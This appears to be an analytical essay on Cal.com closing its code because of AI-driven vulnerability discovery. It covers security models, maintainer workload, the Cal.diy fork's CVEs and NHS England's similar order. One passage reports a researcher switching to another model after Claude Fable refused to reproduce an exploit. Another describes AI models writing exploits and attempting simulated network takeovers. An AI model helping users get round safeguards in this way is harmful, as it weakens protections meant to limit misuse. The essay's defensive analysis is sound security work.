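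If Cal.com replaced half of its remaining old code each year, at an even rate, a flaw present in April 2026 would have about a 63% chance of still being there in December 2026 and a 25% chance after two years. If the company replaced only a fifth each year, the chance after two years would be 64%. But programmers rewrite some parts of the code often and leave others alone for years. The session-token flaw, for example, probably survived in Cal.com from 2023 until January 2026. Flaws in neglected parts could remain useful to attackers long after most of the code has changed.

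Better models counteract this decline. An attacker can search the April code again with each new model, and the models available in December are much stronger than those available in April. For a while, the old copy could become more useful to attackers even as less of it matches the live service. Cal.com can run the same searches, and it knows which parts of the code are still in use. The old copy also contains a limited number of flaws, since nobody can add new ones to it, and once Cal.com fixes a flaw in production, attackers can no longer exploit it there.

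New fixes to the public code can also help attackers, and Anthropic calls a published fix "a roadmap to the bug". Its researchers gave Mythos Preview a list of 100 known flaws in the Linux kernel. The model picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them. Most of the danger is to people who are slow to install updates. Cal.com can update its own servers before it publishes a fix in Cal.diy if its staff find the flaw first. If an outsider publishes the fix, anyone can test whether the commercial service has the same flaw, so Cal.com has to check its private code before they do.

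## Whether public code helps attackers or defenders more

Even if hiding the code slows attackers down, Cal.com could still end up less safe if it loses enough help from outsiders.

### Anderson's symmetry argument

In his 2002 paper *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson concluded that, under standard assumptions, openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He used an existing engineering model for predicting how software becomes more reliable with testing.

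Testers find the easiest flaws first, so each new one takes longer to find. After t hours of testing and fixing, flaws turn up at a rate of roughly K/t, where K depends on the code's initial quality. Suppose closing the code makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the testers had the code and the attacker doesn't, the attacker finds flaws at a rate of only K/(λt), so secrecy helps. But if the testers didn't have the code either, their t hours were worth only t/λ hours of testing with it. They left just enough extra flaws to offset the attacker's slower search, so the rate is K/t again.

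*Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, a later version of Anderson's argument, assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent and follow the same statistical pattern, that testers come across them at random, and that the vendor fixes each one as soon as someone finds it. The advantages to attackers and defenders cancel out only if testers and attackers also face the same difficulty in finding flaws. That condition fails for a closed-source hosted service like Cal.com, because its engineers and scanners can read all the code while attackers see only the running service.

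Anderson considered the case where a vendor's employees have the source code but outside testers don't. He thought the employees' advantage would soon stop mattering, because tens of thousands of outsiders would do far more testing than a few dozen employees. But he had in mind programs that customers install. Cal.com runs several AI scanners on its private code and forbids outsiders to scan its service without permission, so its own staff probably do most of the well-meaning testing. If so, secrecy slows attackers much more than it slows defenders.

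Anderson didn't think open and closed systems were equally secure in practice. He wanted to find out which departures from the ideal case mattered, and suggested studying a program that had split into an open and a closed version. Cal.com and Cal.diy are now such a pair, but nobody can compare them unless Cal.com publishes how many flaws it finds in its private code.

### A race to find the same flaw

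A simple model shows how the loss of outside help could outweigh the gain from slowing attackers. It is only an illustration. Attackers find a given flaw at rate a, the company finds it at rate d, and helpful outsiders find it at rate c. Closing the code divides the attackers' rate by k and removes the outsiders. The chance that an attacker finds the flaw first is then:

- a/(a + d + c) if the code is open
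- (a/k)/(a/k + d) if the code is closed

Closed code lowers the chance only when k is greater than 1 + c/d. Anderson's formula gives the same threshold if the company and outsiders share the testing of the open version and only the company tests the closed version.

Closing the code helps only if outsiders find flaws at less than a fifth of the company's rate when k is 1.2, or less than four times its rate when k is 5. The table gives the chance that an attacker finds a flaw first when attackers search at half the company's rate.

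| Outsiders' rate | Open | Closed, k = 1.2 | Closed, k = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A tenth of the company's | 31% | 29% | 9% |
| The same as the company's | 20% | 29% | 9% |
| Five times the company's | 8% | 29% | 9% |

The attackers' own rate affects how dangerous the situation is, but not whether opening or closing the code is better. In the earlier example, helpful scans had to outnumber hostile ones by about nine to one because the company had finished scanning before the race began, whereas here it keeps scanning.

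Neither of Ahmad's two figures can be used as k, although they resemble the values 1.2 and 5. His "5-10x easier" is too vague, and his 20% increase in detections isn't a speed factor. Suppose a scanner has the same chance of finding each flaw in every hour it runs. If it finds 10 of 100 flaws without the code and 12 with it, the code has made it about 1.2 times as fast. The same 20% increase requires 1.3 times the speed when going from 50 flaws to 60, and twice the speed from 80 to 96, because the last few flaws take so long to find.

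Outside helpers may also keep testing after the code is closed. If they all tested the running service as hard as before, closing the code would always improve the company's odds, even if it slowed them as much as it slowed attackers. The argument for public code therefore depends on helpers giving up, or losing permission to test, once they can't read the code. Cal.com's rule against automated scanning makes that more likely.

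The company also has to keep searching for flaws. If k is 1.2 and the company has no outside helpers to lose, cutting its own searching by a sixth would cancel the whole benefit of secrecy. However, the model measures only who finds a flaw first, not how soon. Delay also has some value, because the company may rewrite the faulty code before anyone finds the flaw.

### How many flaws remain

The race matters only if the company's own scans miss some flaws. Cal.com's scanners find different flaws from one another, which suggests that they miss many. Biologists use the same reasoning to estimate the size of a wild animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, then count how many marked animals appear in a second catch. If there are few, the population is probably large.

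Suppose two scanners each find 20 flaws, and 16 of them are the same. The second scanner found 16 of the first one's 20, so it seems to catch about 80% of the flaws. Its 20 flaws then imply a total of 25, of which the two scanners together have found 24. If they have only four flaws in common, the second scanner seems to catch only about 20%, which implies a total of 100. The two scanners together have found 36, which would leave 64 unfound.

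This estimate assumes that the scanners work independently and that all flaws are equally hard to find. The true total is higher if both scanners tend to catch the easy flaws, and lower if they tend to find different kinds. Cal.com could make this estimate from its six scanners' results, but it has not published how much those results overlap.

Attackers have the advantage when a program has many hard-to-find flaws, whether or not its code is public. Anderson gives the extreme example of a program with a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours to find on average. An attacker who needs only one will find one in about 1,000 hours. A defender who spends a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, and has about a 0.1% chance of having fixed the one the attacker uses. AI makes searching easier for both sides, but it doesn't remove this imbalance.

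Anderson also noted that software can seem reliable after one person has tested it thoroughly, then show several new flaws as soon as someone else tests it. He saw this as a reason to have many testers.

Open-source maintainers often have the opposite experience, with many people reporting the same flaw. *Securing Open Source in the Age of AI* (Aniszczyk, Wheeler and Robinson, 2026), a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation and a sister organisation, describes a dozen people finding one problem at about the same time. These people often run the same tools on the same code, so the overlap may only reflect how similar their tools are, rather than how few flaws remain.

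Duplicates also mean that the number of reports overstates how much outsiders help. If twelve people report the same flaw, the maintainers have to read twelve reports to learn about one problem. Repeated reports are also a warning, because an attacker with the same tool could easily find the flaw too.

### Whether the bigger spender wins

Breunig (2026) argued in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, published on the day of Cal.com's announcement, that security was becoming a spending contest. AI companies charge by the token, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes. The UK's AI Security Institute had allowed Mythos Preview 100 million tokens, worth about $12,500, for each attempt at a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network. The model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and the models tested were still making progress when their tokens ran out. Breunig concluded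 that defenders have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers will spend on exploiting them.

He thought this made open source more important, because every company that relies on a public program can pay to search it for flaws, and together they can spend more than any of them could alone. He acknowledged that attackers will also spend more on a popular program, because a flaw in it gives them more victims.

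Antirez, who created the Redis database, replied that a model's ability matters more than spending, because a model that keeps searching the same code eventually runs out of new paths to explore, and a flaw beyond its ability stays hidden however long it runs. His example is the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Finding it requires spotting a missing check, connecting it to a number that overflows, and recognizing that the two together lead the program into a state that should be impossible.

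The evidence partly supports each of them. Cloudflare kept finding new bugs when it repeated its scans, so spending more helps, at least for a while. But Opus 4.6 rarely managed to exploit the Firefox flaws that Mythos Preview exploited many times, and a larger budget might not have closed that gap. Model quality is probably the harder problem for Cal.com. Discourse put the retail price of a full scan at about $2,000, which a company with millions in revenue can afford often. But if antirez is right, no amount of scanning with a weaker model will catch everything an attacker with a better one can find.

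### The people who have to fix the flaws

Breunig wrote that money limits how much companies can harden their code. For open-source projects, the limit is often how much time a few people have. In May, Stenberg's *The pressure* described how AI had changed his work on curl, the file-transfer program he founded and still leads. The project was getting more than one security report a day, twice the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024. For each report, someone had to confirm the problem, judge how serious it was, write a fix, work out when the mistake had entered the code, and explain it to the public. Stenberg was spending almost all his working days on this, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours.

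Aniszczyk and colleagues estimate that a developer needs one to eight hours to review a single report. At one report a day, that comes to 7 to 56 hours a week before anyone writes a fix. Reports rose even more steeply at other projects. *Just a rumour of a bug is enough* (Willison, 2026) quotes the maintainer of rclone, a program for copying files to cloud storage, who said the project had received about 20 security reports in its first ten years and more than 40 in the past month. About three-quarters of them pointed to something that needed attention.

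The reports improve the software, but most of the flaws are minor. In early November, Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches important open-source projects, sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that his team confirmed five, which it rated low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs. Following the advice in the remaining report would have created the vulnerability it described. By then the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026.

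In September, the same service had found a much more serious flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file to it. Stenberg, in *Scrutinize our assessments*, considered a successful attack unlikely because it required so many conditions to be met together. But curl's security team confirmed the flaw within hours and brought its next release forward by two weeks. Outside help can therefore be very valuable even when most reports are trivial, as long as the team can still pick out the important ones.

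Outside help can also slow a company's own search. In the model, d falls as c rises if the engineers who would have looked for flaws are busy answering reports. Anderson foresaw part of this in 2002, when he wrote that giving outside testers the code makes a vendor's staff fix many more flaws early on, and that avoiding this work could be a rational reason to stay closed. But the flaws exist either way, so a company that stays closed still has to find them.

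Fixes lag behind discoveries even when the best-funded companies do the searching. Risky Bulletin's *Mythos found thousands of critical bugs* gave an early count from Project Glasswing of more than 1,500 confirmed critical bugs, almost 100 of which had patches. Some programmes for maintainers therefore supply fixes as well as reports. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) says the security firm's engineers had joined more than 30 open-source projects by June and had 37 patches accepted. The firm's running tally has since grown to 70 codebases, 2,036 reported potential bugs and 466 accepted fixes.

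Curl responded to the flood of reports by becoming more open. Since 26 October, it has handled reports of minor flaws in public, so that anyone can help judge and fix them, and kept only the serious ones private. Stenberg admits that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit the minor flaws before users have the fix. He accepted the risk because the maintainers could no longer keep up alone.

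### How quickly a fix becomes an attack

Attackers have always been able to use published fixes to see where to look for a flaw, but they used to need time and skill to work out the details. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches security testing, says that finding the relevant change now takes minutes and getting an AI to explain it takes seconds.

A flaw in cohttp, a library for building web servers in the programming language OCaml, shows how short the interval can be. The library is supposed to serve files only from a chosen folder. It removed instructions to move up to a higher folder before decoding the characters in the address, so an attacker could encode those instructions and read other files on the server. OSV's *Path traversal in Cohttp.Path.resolve_local_file* (2026) dates the report of the flaw to 11 August 2026, the publication of the proposed fix to 14 August, and the release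 of the corrected version to 20 August.

Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge professor who helped write the fix, said in a post that Willison quotes that his website began receiving disguised requests of this kind within about ten minutes of the fix becoming public. Web servers get random probes all the time, so the timing could be a coincidence. His own experiment is stronger evidence. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes him as saying that his AI agents found the exploit when he told them only roughly what the problem was. An attacker who had heard a rumour could have done the same before any fix was public.

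Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) puts the average time to exploit a vulnerability at about minus seven days, which means that attacks typically begin a week before a patch exists. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports that the figure was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024. The average is negative because attackers found flaws before the vendor fixed them, so it doesn't measure how fast they work from a published fix. The problem also affects closed software. One example in *M-Trends 2026* is Microsoft's SharePoint, which customers can install on their own servers.

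Patching quickly matters most to people who run their own copies. Anderson cites security researcher Eric Rescorla's argument that if a program has an almost endless supply of unrelated flaws, finding and publishing one may do more harm than good. Computers with the patch become only slightly safer, while those without it become very easy to attack. Cal.com's hosted customers avoid this problem if the company updates its servers first, so keeping its fixes private mainly protects customers who host the software themselves.

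Cal.com still has to patch the open-source components it uses as quickly as it did when its code was public, because attackers can immediately try each newly published flaw on every service that might contain the affected component.

### Who has the best tools

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to give defenders a head start, but it was short. A month after the announcement, Schneier noted in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which anyone could already use, to be about as capable. The security company Aisle had also reproduced Anthropic's published results with smaller, cheaper models. That doesn't show those models were as good as Mythos, because reproducing a known result is easier than finding a new flaw.

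Attackers who want to avoid an AI company's safeguards can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* reports the institute's later results on the 32-step network. By July, the best publicly released closed models completed it in six and seven of ten attempts, and the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed it once. An open-weight model had matched Mythos's first success within about three months, though much less reliably. That gives a software company little time to fix every vulnerability the restricted models can find, especially if it doesn't have access to them.

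Safeguards can also hinder defenders. When Madhavapeddy tried to reproduce the OCaml exploit, Claude Fable refused, so he switched to DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to a reader's comment on Schneier's post, he also asked for access to Project Glasswing on behalf of the OCaml team. Maintainers who follow the rules may have to wait for approval, which could give a head start to attackers who use a model that doesn't refuse.

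Aniszczyk and colleagues warn of a split among defenders too, between developers who can pay for these tools and those who can't. In *Security and Vendor response*, Saini describes a related problem of unequal access to fixes. Companies pool the flaws that AI finds, prepare patches in secret, and give them to paying subscribers or approved members before the public. This keeps attackers from studying the patches early, but people without early access stay exposed for longer.

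A rich vendor can find and fix many flaws in closed code. Microsoft patched a record 570 vulnerabilities in one month and about 620 the next, which Schneier attributes to AI and considers a good example of AI helping defenders more than attackers. In the model, Microsoft has a very high d, so publishing its code would be worthwhile only if an enormous number of outsiders helped. These counts don't measure how many flaws remain or how many flaws attackers had already found. Cal.com is far smaller than Microsoft, but it also has far less code to search.

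### Infrastructure and single applications

Most of the evidence for outside help comes from software that a huge number of other products depend on. Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations. Anthropic scans it for free, and an engineer from Trail of Bits spent a week examining it and found 22 issues, one of them a confirmed vulnerability at the time, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*. Even so, Stenberg doesn't expect the companies that use curl to pay for enough developers to handle the work. Breunig hopes these companies will share the cost of security, but so far they have done so more for finding flaws than for fixing them.

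Fewer people have a reason to help secure an application like Cal.com. Customers of the hosted service rely on the company for security, and few other products are built on its code. Programmes for maintainers favour essential or critical projects, and scheduling software might not qualify. Attackers may also be less interested in Cal.com than in curl, where a flaw could expose far more computers, but Cal.com's customer data still makes it worth attacking.

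Small applications now get some outside attention. Ott describes in *at machine speed* how the makers of Kirby, a content management system for websites, received eight security reports within a couple of days, six of them valid. They called the resulting update their biggest security release in more than 14 years. As far as they knew, nobody had used the flaws in an attack. Cal.com had similar help from at least three AI security companies while its code was public. Some of these companies are looking for customers and may lose interest once most software firms have bought a scanner.

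Nobody has published c and d for the same company, but figures from two similar companies allow a very rough estimate. Metabase was getting about ten reports a week, or 43 a month, and Discourse fixed 50 issues found by its own scans in one monthly release. If half of Metabase's reports described real, separate flaws, outsiders would be finding flaws at about 0.4 times the company's rate, and closing the code would help only if it slowed attackers by a factor of more than about 1.4. If all the reports described real, separate flaws, the factor would have to be more than about 1.9. Discourse's 50 issues probably included a backlog of old flaws that its scans won't find again, so the true threshold may be higher.

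Cal.com could replace this guess with data by publishing how many serious flaws its scanners found in the year before April 2026 and how many such flaws outsiders reported first.

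## Cal.diy: what was released and what was left out

Cal.diy is a scheduling program that people install on their own servers. Cal.com offers no hosted version. According to its README, *Cal.diy*, all the code is under the MIT licence, and the program runs without a licence key or Cal.com account. The README also calls it a fork of Cal.com, although it is the original public repository under a new name.

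### What stayed and what went

Williams published the full list of changes when Cal.com made the split, and the current README agrees with it.

| Feature | In Cal.diy? |
| --- | --- |
| Personal booking pages, event types and availability rules | Yes |
| Connections to Google, Microsoft and other calendars | Yes |
| Video calls, payments and other add-ons from the app store | Yes |
| Version 2 of the API, through which other programs can manage bookings | Yes |
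| Version 1 of the API | No |
| Teams and Organizations, with permissions for different roles | No |
| Routing Forms, which send a visitor to the right person | No |
| Workflows, which send reminders and follow-ups automatically | No |
| Insights, the reporting dashboards | No |
| Single sign-on | No |
| Instant Booking, AI phone calls and logs of changes to bookings | No |

Other websites disagree about whether Cal.diy includes round-robin booking, which shares incoming meetings among several staff. Neither Williams nor the README lists it among the removed features, but Williams does list team availability and team booking flows, and round-robin booking needs more than one host. Use Apify's *Self-Host Cal.com (Cal.diy) with Docker* confirms that it is gone, along with collective events, where several hosts must all be free. Use Apify (2026) acknowledges that its guide to Calendly alternatives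 recommended self-hosted Cal.com for team scheduling until the site rebuilt the page on 26 September. Pages that still list round-robin booking are probably also out of date.

Most of the cuts follow Cal.com's old rule that features for one person were open and features for several people were paid. Workflows are an exception in practice, because a therapist who works alone also wants to send reminders. Cal.diy still has webhooks (El Haddad, 2026, *Cal.com (Cal.diy) + Chatwoot + Twenty CRM*), which send a message to another program whenever someone makes a booking. A self-hoster with some technical skill could have that program send the reminders.

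Williams wrote that all free features remain. A commenter in the Hacker News thread on Cal.diy said their self-hosted copy had team features, though "a bit hacky", and that they expected to lose them. Both can be right if those features came from the enterprise code, which required a subscription.

### What the MIT licence changes

Anyone may now take Cal.diy, add features and sell the result as a closed product, which the AGPL didn't allow. Williams said Cal.com wanted to give the community "the most permissive scheduling platform possible". The change reverses Pumfleet's earlier move from MIT to the AGPL, but Cal.com risks less this time because the features businesses pay for are no longer in the public code.

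One Hacker News commenter was tempted to add the paid features back, which the licence allows, using the README's list of removed features as a plan. The commenter joked that the AI tokens would cost less than a $630 web address, but that estimate leaves out maintenance, which is most of the work in software that has to keep up with other companies' calendars.

People already running the old version may keep using its AGPL code, but they have to deal with new security flaws themselves. If they switch to Cal.diy, they share that work with others but lose the team features. Companies can also pay for the enterprise edition and run it on their own servers.

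As a fourth option, self-hosters could start from the last AGPL version and copy in fixes from Cal.diy as they appear, since MIT code can go into an AGPL program. This would get harder as the two versions diverged.

### The advice against production use

In a warning at the top of the README, Cal.com "strictly" recommends Cal.diy for personal, non-production use. A commenter in the Hacker News thread contrasted this with a blog post from about a year earlier, in which Cal.com told companies with sensitive information that self-hosting open-source scheduling software could add "an extra layer of security". The commenter called the change a bait and switch. Another replied that the statements are compatible because self-hosting is more secure only when done properly, and that Cal.com was just limiting its liability.

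Cal.com still sells a self-hosted commercial version, and directly below the warning it invites businesses to ask its sales team for access. The warning therefore applies to Cal.diy, not to self-hosting in general, and Cal.com could still use the old blog post to advertise the paid edition.

The warning has no legal force over users, because the MIT licence lets a clinic or law firm run Cal.diy in production. The README includes commands for setting up a production database and instructions for five hosting companies. Williams wrote that before the handover the company had treated the public repository as "a production codebase, not an afterthought". A third commenter suspected that the warning was meant to signal that security fixes would get less priority from now on. The project's record since April lends some support to that suspicion.

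### Who maintains it

Williams says former Cal.com interns maintain Cal.diy, and that they worked on real features and production problems during their internships. He doesn't say whether the company pays them. Cal.com's engineers concentrate on the commercial product. The README describes the project as community-maintained and open to outside contributions. But the repository still belongs to Cal.com's GitHub account, so the company could replace the maintainers or change the licence of future versions.

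The maintainers took over a large backlog. Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, counted 1,423 open issues on 15 April. The repository's history had 16,437 commits, or saved changes, around the end of May, and a personal copy from around July had 16,478. The increase of only 41 suggests that the maintainers were accepting few changes.

Work on Cal.diy has continued. In late November, OpenAlternative listed its last commit as 15 days old. The latest release listed was version 6.2.0, which predates the split, so the maintainers had gone seven months without publishing a numbered release of their own.

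Anyone who downloads the newest release gets the old Cal.com, paid features included, as shown by the change to the team members page listed in NewReleases' *github calcom/cal.diy v6.2.0*. The release also contains version 1.13.5 of axios, a widely used component for sending web requests. Williams says the company later moved to axios 1.15.0 to fix critical vulnerabilities. To get that fix, and code that is entirely under the MIT licence, a self-hoster has to build the program from the current repository.

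It isn't clear whether a ready-made alternative exists. The README links to a Docker image, but the example it gives is for version 5.6.19, which is even older. El Haddad found no published image in September and told readers to build their own. That is consistent with Cal.com's email to enterprise customers, which said it would stop publishing images. The README's link probably predates that change.

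### The recorded vulnerabilities

The public catalogue gained at least six entries under Cal.diy's name between May and August 2026.

| Entry | Published | Flaw | Versions listed | Fix in the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-9303 | 23 May | Another website can make a user's browser send requests | Up to 4.9.4 | None |
| CVE-2026-9304 | 23 May | An attacker can make the server fetch addresses it shouldn't | Up to 4.9.4 | None |
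| CVE-2026-9349 | 24 May | Outsiders can obtain some booking information | 4.9.0 to 4.9.4 | None |
| CVE-2026-63768 | 20 July | A trusted link can send visitors to a malicious site | Up to 6.2.0 | Proposed change |
| CVE-2024-58355 | 23 July | Code hidden in a booking question runs in visitors' browsers | Up to 4.7.15 | Version 4.7.16 |
| CVE-2026-57858 | 12 August | Code hidden in an analytics setting runs in visitors' browsers | 2.1.1 to 6.2.0 | None |

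All six were in the code before Cal.diy existed, so they can't be used to judge the quality of the interns' work. They show that outsiders were still searching the public code and reporting what they found.

According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-9349* (2026), an attacker could exploit that flaw without an account by altering the values that record who cancelled or rescheduled a booking. The severity is medium, and someone has published a working exploit. The entry also states that the finder's side contacted the vendor early and got no response. The same sentence appears in the other two May entries, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9303* (2026) and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-9304* (2026). None of them gives a date or recipient for the contact, so the message may have gone to the company when the interns were responsible, or to the interns when the company was. In April, by contrast, Strix had praised the engineers for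 responding quickly.

The missing fixes are harder to interpret, partly because some of the May flaws may have disappeared before anyone catalogued them. Cal.com published more than a hundred releases between 4.9.4 and the split, and Williams mentions earlier work on two of the same types of flaw, including tighter limits on which addresses the server may fetch. People also rarely update these records. GCVE's *CVE-2026-9304* (2026) was the same in late October as on 26 May, and would look the same whether or not the maintainers had fixed the flaw.

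The July flaw occurs when a user connects a video service, which sends them back to Cal.diy with a value showing where to go next. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-63768* (2026) describes how an attacker could write their own value, because Cal.diy didn't sign it, and use a trusted link for phishing. Williams had listed signed values among the protections added before the handover, so that work probably missed this case. OSV's *cal.diy 6.2.0 Conferencing OAuth Callback Open Redirect via Unsigned State* (2026) links to a proposed fix in the repository but names no release that contains it.

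The August flaw is the most serious of those that affect recent versions. Cal.diy lets the owner of an event add an analytics ID, which it copies into a script on the booking page without checking it. An attacker with an account can enter code in place of the ID, and every visitor's browser then runs it. The code can steal login cookies or copy itself to other events. A strict content security policy can make browsers block injected scripts, but according to the README, Cal.diy enforces one only on the login page.

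The flaw matters little on a personal installation, where the only event owner is the person who runs it, and they gain nothing by attacking their own visitors. It would have been far more dangerous on Cal.com's hosted service, where any stranger can sign up for free.

VulnCheck's *Cal.com Cal.diy 6.2.0 Stored XSS via BookingPageTagManager Analytics Tracking ID* credits Ashton Richards with finding the flaw and lists no fixed version. In OSV's record of the same name (2026), the description lists version 6.2.0 as affected, but the machine-readable data marks 6.2.0 as the fix and leaves it off the list of vulnerable versions. The July record has the same error. A tool that checks installed software against this data could wrongly report that a self-hosted copy of 6.2.0 is safe from both flaws.

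### Too little for users, or too much for attackers

Critics complained that Cal.com had removed too much from Cal.diy and also that it had left too much code public. Both complaints can be true because they concern different parts of the program.

A business with several staff may reasonably find Cal.diy too limited. For one person it does most of what the old version did, but the hosted service is also free for individuals, so the main remaining reasons to choose Cal.diy are control over the data and the freedom to change the code. These still attract people, and the repository's stars rose 23%, from 41,161 on 15 April to 50,443 in late November. Some of the people who starred it in that period may have thought it was the full product, since OpenAlternative still lists it as Cal.com.

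A Hacker News commenter also questioned the company's stated motive, arguing that Cal.diy was the same code without the enterprise features, so security couldn't have been the real reason for closing the rest. The public code includes the login system, the booking logic and the calendar connections, where a flaw would do the most harm. Some of these overlap with the systems that Pumfleet said the company had rewritten.

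Some evidence suggests that the two versions were still closely related in April. Williams lists six security fixes that engineers had copied from one repository to the other. Three were updates to outside components, which any program using them would have needed. The other three corrected mistakes in Cal.com's own code that both versions shared, including one that let users reach records by changing an identifier. INCIBE's *CVE-2024-58355* (2026) gives an older example. It is catalogued under Cal.diy, but the sample address in its description belongs to Cal.com's commercial service.

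Williams describes the copying in the past tense and doesn't promise to continue it. If Cal.com has stopped, Cal.diy's users won't get fixes for flaws that the company finds privately in code the two still share. If the company continues, each fix it publishes gives attackers a hint about the commercial service. Publishing less code would have reduced this problem but made Cal.diy even less useful.

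### Forks and alternatives

No independent fork on the scale of OpenTofu or Valkey seems to have appeared. Ecosyste.ms counted 12,609 forks in April, but GitHub counts every personal copy as a fork, including those made to propose a single change. One Hacker News commenter took the lack of a community fork as a sign that few people had been using the open-source version. Another thought that anyone who wanted the features would find it cleaner to have an AI extract a specification from the old code and write a new program. Others called the code needlessly complicated, which would also put off volunteers. Companies whose businesses depended on the software backed Valkey and OpenTofu, but Cal.com's public code had no obvious equivalent.

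Some self-hosters moved to other software. A commenter recommended calrs, a young AGPL program that people at the software company Vates had written largely with AI. Use Apify suggests Easy!Appointments for businesses with several staff, but warns that it doesn't replace the round-robin routing in Calendly's team plan. El Haddad stays with Cal.diy and combines it with two other open-source programs, for customer messages and sales contacts, on a server that normally costs $100 a month. He tells readers to consider the warning about production use before trusting Cal.diy with customers' bookings.

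The commenter who planned to cancel two companies' Cal.com subscriptions named Cal.diy as a possible replacement. When someone pointed out who maintains it, the commenter said this didn't matter, because they would only pay for hosted software if they were free to leave without losing features.

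## NHS England and others that faced the same choice

Fifteen days after Cal.com's announcement, NHS England, which runs the National Health Service in England, told its software teams to make their public code private for much the same reason. It doesn't sell its software, so nobody could accuse it of closing the code to turn free users into paying ones.

### The order of 29 April

The instruction came in an internal guidance note called SDLC-8. According to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026), the note required all source code repositories to be "private by default" from 11 May. A repository could stay public only if there was an "explicit and exceptional need" and NHS England's Engineering Board approved it. Teams had one week to ask for an exemption.

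The note argued that public repositories can reveal design decisions and configuration details as well as code, and that AI models such as Mythos can now take in and reason about large amounts of this material. A spokesperson told Digital Health News that NHS England was "temporarily restricting access" to some of its code while it assessed the effect of new AI models.

*Open by Default After AI* (Kimmich and John, 2026), a policy brief from the industry body OpenUK, reports that NHS England acted after researchers in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's restricted-access programme, told it about vulnerabilities. Vlad-Stefan Harbuz, who runs the Software Stewardship Lab, a non-profit that works to protect open-source software, was one of the people who raised the alarm. His group had early access to Mythos and found flaws in the NHS's open-source software. He said that attacks exploiting these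 flaws could seriously affect public services, but that restricting access to the code "will not improve security".

Harbuz also said the flaws were "not unique to the NHS". This may mean that some were in components that many organisations share, which would stay public even if NHS England closed its own repositories. Like Cal.com, NHS England had learned of serious flaws from outsiders who could read its code, and its response made such reports less likely.

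AI may not have been NHS England's only reason. In December 2025, four months before Anthropic announced Mythos, NHS England took down its web pages on open-source policy. It called this a routine clean-up, but a source told Digital Health News (*NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*) that the real reasons were security concerns and a belief that NHS England couldn't maintain open-source software. Cal.com's critics suspected a commercial motive behind its security argument, whereas NHS England's other motive may have been a shortage of staff.

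### What the repositories held

NHS England has 1,287 public repositories, 371 of them active, according to UK Public Sector Code by Org. The most popular include building blocks for NHS web pages, templates for new projects and advice for programmers. Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, the health service's old technology unit, wrote on his blog, shkspr.mobi, that most NHS repositories contain this kind of material, along with data sets and research tools. He saw nothing in them that could realistically lead to a security incident.

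He is probably right about most of them. Hiding the design of a web page achieves little, since every visitor's browser receives it anyway. But SDLC-8 applied the same rule to all the code, including repositories that were closer to live services. *Public code does not stay public by itself* (Näder, 2026) lists code and documentation for primary care, vaccinations and screening among the material NHS England has withdrawn, and Harbuz's findings suggest that at least some NHS code contained flaws worth attacking.

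Eden also pointed to the NHS's Covid contact-tracing app, whose code the NHS published as soon as the app was available. Millions of people installed it, hostile governments had reason to study it, and he says the open code caused no security incidents. But the app, like most of Discourse's years as open source, came before AI was good at searching code for vulnerabilities.

### The objections

Eden thought the order came too late to work, because other people had already copied the code and AI companies had probably trained models on it. He had helped back up every NHS repository, and the licences allow anyone to republish the copies. He also listed government policies that the order contradicted, including the NHS's own service standard, under which teams should make their code available for reuse unless they have a good reason not to. More than 2,000 people signed a petition against the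 closure.

The Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for software anyone can use, study and change, objected on 4 May. Its *NHS England should not hide public code behind closed doors* (2026) argues, much as Discourse and Strix had against Cal.com, that closing code shuts out helpers more than attackers.

Hiding the code could still slow attackers down, as with Cal.com. But Eden's point about copies is stronger against NHS England, because the code it was withdrawing had been public until that day, while Cal.com had already rewritten its most sensitive systems in private. Copies of the NHS code will become less useful as the NHS changes its software.

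Some outside experts disagreed with the order, but Saif Abed, who advises health organisations on cybersecurity, told Digital Health News it was a sensible temporary step. He expected NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan to deal with it. Kimmich and John wrote in September that NHS England had published no threat model.

### The government's own guidance

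The Government Digital Service (GDS), which sets standards for the British government's online services, published *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector* on 14 May, three days after the order took effect. It doesn't name NHS England, but it rejects making code "private by default".

GDS concedes more to Cal.com's side than Eden or the FSFE did. It accepts that reading the source code helps attackers work faster and with less uncertainty, and that AI may increase this advantage. But it calls the advantage modest compared with the weaknesses themselves and how slowly system owners fix them, and hiding the code solves neither problem. GDS therefore wants departments to keep publishing code and focus on fixing flaws faster.

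GDS offers little evidence that the advantage from having source code is modest. It attributes its view of the main risks to "user research" and gives no results comparing attacks with and without the code. The XBOW tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 support GDS's warning that better models may gain more from the code.

Departments may still close code in some cases. Taken together, the recommendations amount to this procedure:

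1. Bring the system up to a minimum standard. It needs a named owner, a way for outsiders to report flaws, evidence of secure design, automatic checks for vulnerable components, and deadlines for fixing serious flaws. The code must not contain passwords or keys.
2. If publishing the code would still create a specific and credible route to harm, write a short threat model. This states who the attacker is, what the attacker would gain from the code, and how harm would realistically follow.
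3. Close only the code that the threat model covers, for a limited time, and review the decision periodically.

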